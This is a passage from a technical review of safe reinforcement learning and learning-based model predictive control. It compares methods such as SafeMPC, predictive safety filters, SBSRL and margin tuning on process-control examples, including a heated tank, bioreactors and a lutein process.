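In this formula, B limits the size and roughness of g, λ is the noise level and γ measures how much the data could reveal about g. For example, β would be 8.9 with B = 1, λ = 0.5, γ = 10 and ω = 0.01, and the error bounds would be more than four times as wide as with β = 2.

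*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) contrasts its guarantee, which covers the system's whole operating life, with the usual chance constraints in MPC, which apply to each time step separately. But the plant in the paper's theorem has no random disturbances, so it can break a limit only if the error bounds are wrong. The heated tank has normally distributed disturbances that would eventually push it over 420 K whatever the controller did, so no algorithm could offer it the same guarantee.

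### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter uses return plans to check the actions of a separate learner. The learner proposes an action, and the filter searches for a plan that begins with it, stays within the limits under every plausible model and ends in the safe region. If the filter finds one, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter changes the action or continues with the last valid plan. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) develops a probabilistic version of this filter.

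The filter does the same job as a shield, but it solves an optimisation problem at every step instead of looking up the answer in a table prepared from an abstract model. This lets it handle continuous temperatures and flows directly. It can also protect a Q-learning controller from the first step, provided the model's error bounds are correct and the system starts in the safe region.

In their 2019 paper, Koller and colleagues object that the learner and the filter work separately. In the tank, the learner might select more heat at every step because hotter batches yield more reward, while the filter keeps replacing that action with cooling. The temperature could then oscillate below the limit, yielding less reward than a steady policy. SafeMPC avoids this by planning for reward and safety together. It can plan a long path for reward and a short one for returning to safety, as long as both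 begin with the same action. Adding the longer path improved exploration of the pendulum for every plan length above one step.

Pan and colleagues rightly object that filters need a description of the process and a way to handle its randomness, which takes away part of the appeal of reinforcement learning. However, their own method needs a simulator that provides both.

### Safety in every episode

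Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to find the worst plausible model. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a finite number of sample models from a Gaussian process and requires each policy to be safe in all of them:

expected cost under sample m ≤ κ − margin, for every m

where κ is the cost budget. With enough samples, at least one will probably be very close to the real plant, and the margin covers the remaining gap. After each episode, the algorithm clips the samples to fit the new error bounds, so policies that failed under an implausible sample may now pass.

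To gather information, the learner must also choose policies that visit states and actions whose total predicted uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy meets this threshold, the learner uses it. If no safe policy does, the learner stops exploring and keeps the most rewarding safe policy.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2ν, the policy in every episode of learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. Pan and colleagues' method has no guarantee that covers the whole of learning. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee limits only the average cost, though, so a single episode may still go over budget. If each bad step costs 1, keeping the expected cost within a budget of ω would also satisfy the joint chance constraint.

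Such a strict budget would be very hard to meet with the proof's own margin,

margin = ζ √d T² C / σ

where ζ is the permitted gap between the plant and the closest sample, d the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C the largest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For a ten-step tank with one state variable, noise of 1 K per step and a budget of 0.01, the margin has to be below 0.01. One sample would therefore have to match the tank to within 0.0001 K.

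The number of samples needed grows quickly as the permitted gap shrinks. If about one sample in 150 were close enough, the algorithm would need about 680 samples for ν = 0.01. If samples had to match equally well in three independent state variables, the algorithm would need 15 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples suffice in practice.

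SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs on each. A version that checked only the average model violated the constraint in both tasks, which supports allowing for uncertainty in the constraint.

SBSRL also drove a real remote-controlled race car around an obstacle, making 60 decisions a second. It started with recorded drives, then improved its reward on the car while remaining safe. This is stronger evidence about learning on a physical system than most of the simulations above, but it comes from only three training runs. A method that failed in half of all runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three. The experiment also used a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

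SBSRL may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because its theorem compares the result only with policies reachable through a continuous series of safe ones. The learner can't reach a better policy if every route to it from the current policy passes through unsafe ones. Vignola and colleagues also note that someone has to reset the system after every episode, and that extending the guarantee to limits on each state remains future work.

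### Linear systems in continuous operation

*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) presents a learner that operates in one continuous run, so it needs no resets. The system is linear with normally distributed disturbances, and the cost is quadratic in the state and control input.

Their controller limits the spread of the state around a fixed operating point. If that point is 9.3 K below the tank's limit and the temperature may exceed it with a probability of 1% at any step, the standard deviation must be at most 4 K (a variance of 16 K²). The algorithm first finds the policy with the lowest cost under the most favourable plausible dynamics. It then moves from that policy towards a known safe one until the constraint holds even with an allowance for errors.

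Suppose the low-cost policy has a predicted variance of 15 K² and an error allowance of 5 K², while the safe policy has 8 K² and 2 K². The totals are 20 K² and 10 K², so the algorithm aims for a mixture of 60% low-cost policy and 40% safe policy, which totals exactly 16 K². As data reduce the error allowances, the algorithm can move closer to the low-cost policy.

Their regret of order √T improves on the best earlier result for systems with several state variables, which had a regret of order T^(2/3) and required the limits to hold for every possible disturbance within a bounded set. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the actual regrets also depend on constants that may be large.

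The probability applies to each limit at each step, not to the whole run, so a long run may still contain many violations during learning.

### What the designer has to know

All three guarantees for learning start from something safe:

| Method | Safe starting point | Assumptions about the plant | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC | A backup controller and a region it can hold | Smooth unknown error with a known bound, no random disturbances | No violation at any time, with probability at least 1 − ω |
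| SBSRL | A policy that is safe under every model the prior knowledge allows | Smooth unknown error with a known bound, normally distributed noise | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with probability at least 1 − 2ν |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | A stable linear controller that meets the limits with room to spare | Linear dynamics of bounded size, normally distributed noise | Each limit at each step, with a chosen probability |

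A plant that already runs under a conventional controller may provide an initial safe region and backup controller, but Koller and colleagues write that suitable ones are difficult to find for general systems. Even a controller that has performed well may not be able to recover from every state in a chosen region.

The bound B on the unknown error may be even harder to justify. Suppose a reaction heats the tank slowly up to 415 K and much faster above that. Data from below 410 K would look smooth, so a designer might choose a small B. The Gaussian process would then predict slow heating at 416 K too, with error bounds that are too narrow. The algorithm would give no warning, because it uses these bounds to decide what is safe.

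Vignola and colleagues suggest obtaining the prior model from recorded data or a simulator and using B to cover the difference from the real system. The designer must then know how wrong the simulator could be. Pan and colleagues' method also depends on this knowledge, but less visibly, because the knowledge is contained in the assumed spread of the simulator's parameters.

### Tuning an MPC margin during operation

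The closest counterpart to Pan and colleagues' margin search is Capone and colleagues' method of learning an MPC margin during operation. Pan and colleagues draw a line through the last two estimated success rates, whereas Capone and colleagues fit a curve to all the results so far:

P(limits hold with margin b) = s(q(b))

A Gaussian process models q, and the S-shaped function s converts q into a probability. With the logistic function, for example, q = 0 gives 50% and q = 4.6 gives 99%. Using all the data makes the estimate less sensitive to one lucky or unlucky set of runs.

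After changing the margin, the algorithm waits for the system to settle, since early measurements would partly reflect the old margin. It then records whether the limits hold at each step, updates the curve and chooses the next margin. The controller can have a separate margin for each limit and each step of its plan. At regular intervals, and whenever no margin seems safe enough, the algorithm tries a random one to avoid missing part of the range.

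The method needs only an approximate linear model and doesn't require the distribution of the disturbances. However, the system has to remain stable with every margin the algorithm might try, and at least one margin has to do better than the target. The theorem guarantees a satisfactory margin once there are enough data. This guarantee applies to the long-run share of safe steps and doesn't cover safety while the algorithm is trying margins.

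Capone and colleagues note that the method also works for separate episodes, such as batches, if their starting states are drawn independently from one distribution. Waiting for the system to settle is then unnecessary. But a ten-day bioreactor batch might give only one yes-or-no result, so for such a process the designer would still have to tune the margin in simulation.

### The contests with nonlinear MPC

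Pan and colleagues and Mowbray and colleagues both compared their learned controllers with nonlinear MPC. The lutein study used policy optimisation, not Q-learning, and its objective mainly rewards lutein at the end of the batch:

| Process | Controller | Runs that broke a limit | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor | MPC | 53% | 0.168 g/L |
| Bioreactor | Q-learning without margin | 82% | 0.169 g/L |
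| Bioreactor | Q-learning with margin | 1% | 0.166 g/L |
| Semi-batch reactor | MPC | 66% | 714 mol |
| Semi-batch reactor | Q-learning without margin | 44% | 680 mol |
| Semi-batch reactor | Q-learning with margin | 9% | 532 mol |
| Lutein process | MPC | 85% | 11.58 |
| Lutein process | Learned policy with margin | 0% | 15.23 |

The MPC violation rates for the first two processes may be slightly too low. In the bioreactor, MPC broke one limit in 12% of runs and the other in 53%, so the share of runs with any violation is 53% only if every run that broke the first limit also broke the second. Otherwise it could be as high as 65%. For the semi-batch reactor, it could be up to 72%.

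In all three tests, MPC used the average parameter values and had no margin. In the first two, the fair comparison is with Q-learning without a margin, which broke the limits more often than MPC in the bioreactor and less often in the semi-batch reactor, so neither method is clearly safer. The large improvement appears only when Q-learning has a margin. These results are therefore evidence for margins, but provide little evidence about Q-learning itself.

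Pan and colleagues say MPC violated the constraints because it meets them only in expectation. This is true of the version they tested, but MPC can also use constraint margins, as in the work of Bradford and of Gracia and colleagues.

Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark isn't a state-of-the-art method such as stochastic MPC, which also accounts for uncertainty in the model. They expect their method to be competitive with stochastic MPC but don't test this. They say they can't tell how much of their method's advantage comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the Gaussian process's description of the uncertainty, but they believe both contribute.

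Another reason for the low MPC score in the lutein study is that the controller often found no plan that met the limits, and then solved a substitute problem that minimised the violation. Its objective had a standard deviation of 4.07, compared with 0.096 for the learned policy. Even the fixed control sequences in the study scored about 16.65, so the poor result probably reflects this fallback more than a general weakness of planning with a model. A margin might have prevented many of the failures to find a plan by keeping the process further from the limits.

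The comparison partly favours reinforcement learning. The learned policy outperformed MPC on the lutein process, even though it had only a model fitted to 32 batches and MPC had the true equations with average parameters. This shows that a rough model with good estimates of its errors can be more useful than an accurate model without them.

A fairer test would give MPC the same information and safety requirement as the Q-learning controller. The designer would tune the MPC margins on the simulator for the same ω, add a stochastic MPC controller that uses the parameter distribution, and compare the rewards of all controllers that pass a joint safety test on fresh runs. The test should also include a plant that differs from the simulator, since a learned controller may be more or less sensitive to model errors than one that plans at every step.

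Q-learning was faster in operation, taking about 0.03 seconds to choose an action in the semi-batch reactor, compared with 0.4 seconds for MPC. The difference does not matter in practice for this reactor, which needs a decision every 24 minutes. Neither controller would be fast enough for a race car that needs one every 17 milliseconds.

Q-learning's speed matters more for tuning. Testing one margin on 1,000 runs of ten steps takes about five minutes with Q-learning and 67 minutes with MPC if the runs are sequential. But Q-learning has to be trained first. If the semi-batch reactor also needed 200,000 training episodes, choosing the actions during training could take up to 17 hours, enough time to test 15 margins with MPC. Pan and colleagues expect Q-learning to need more preparation than MPC, but consider the faster decisions later worth it.

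Planning with a model is also becoming faster. Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, run a robust adaptive MPC method in real time on a graphics processor. They applied it to a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and eight unknown parameters, and to a real drone that estimated in flight how much acceleration its thrust produced. The method calculates how much future measurements are guaranteed to reduce the uncertainty, so later steps of the plan need smaller safety margins. Most adaptive methods instead plan as if the current uncertainty will last. The method requires known bounds on the disturbances and unknown parameters, and would not suit a process whose equations are unknown.

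### How model-free is a margin tuned on a simulator?

Pan and colleagues call their method model-free, which is technically correct because the learning updates use sampled results and the finished controller chooses actions without predicting the next state. But almost every other part of the method relies on a model, the simulator, which produces the training batches, supplies the oracle values and tests each margin.

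The simulator also contains more information than the MPC benchmark received, because it draws the uncertain parameters from their assumed distributions, while the benchmark used only their averages.

Mowbray and colleagues ask, "if a model is available, why not use model predictive control (MPC)?" They answer that reinforcement learning only needs samples from the model, not smooth equations or a formula for how uncertainty spreads through them. This is an advantage when the simulator has switches, delays or code that the designer can't inspect. It matters much less for the two reactors in Pan and colleagues' tests, because an ordinary MPC program could handle their equations.

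Kandel and Moura's Q-learning, which starts without a simulator or earlier data, is closer to what a newcomer might expect "model-free" to mean.

### Choosing by prior knowledge

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows before the first real run:

| Available beforehand | Approach to try first |
|---|---|
| Smooth equations, a realistic range of parameters and enough time to plan each action | MPC with margins tuned in simulation, or stochastic MPC |
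| A realistic simulator that can only produce sample runs, or too little time to plan | Constrained Q-learning with a margin tuned after training |
| A safe controller, a rough model and error bounds that the designer can justify | Learning-based MPC or a predictive safety filter |
| A stable plant, an approximate linear model and violations that do little harm | MPC with margins learned during operation |
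| Records of varied batches but no reliable equations | A simulator learned from the data, with larger margins where data are scarce |
| No model, no records and violations that do little harm | Q-learning with margins based on prediction errors |

A designer who has a good simulator should first tune the constraint margins of an MPC controller, even if the goal is to use Q-learning. The designer can then test whether the Q-learning controller outperforms the tuned MPC controller under the same simulated disturbances.

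If a violation could injure someone and the designer can't justify the error bounds, none of these methods makes exploration on the plant safe. The learner should then stay in simulation, or within the operating range that the existing controller has already covered.

The methods can also be combined. In the semi-batch reactor, a filter with a simple heat model could enforce the 420 K limit while Q-learning maximises the product. Adding a margin to the Q-learning controller would keep it from constantly proposing actions that the filter has to replace.
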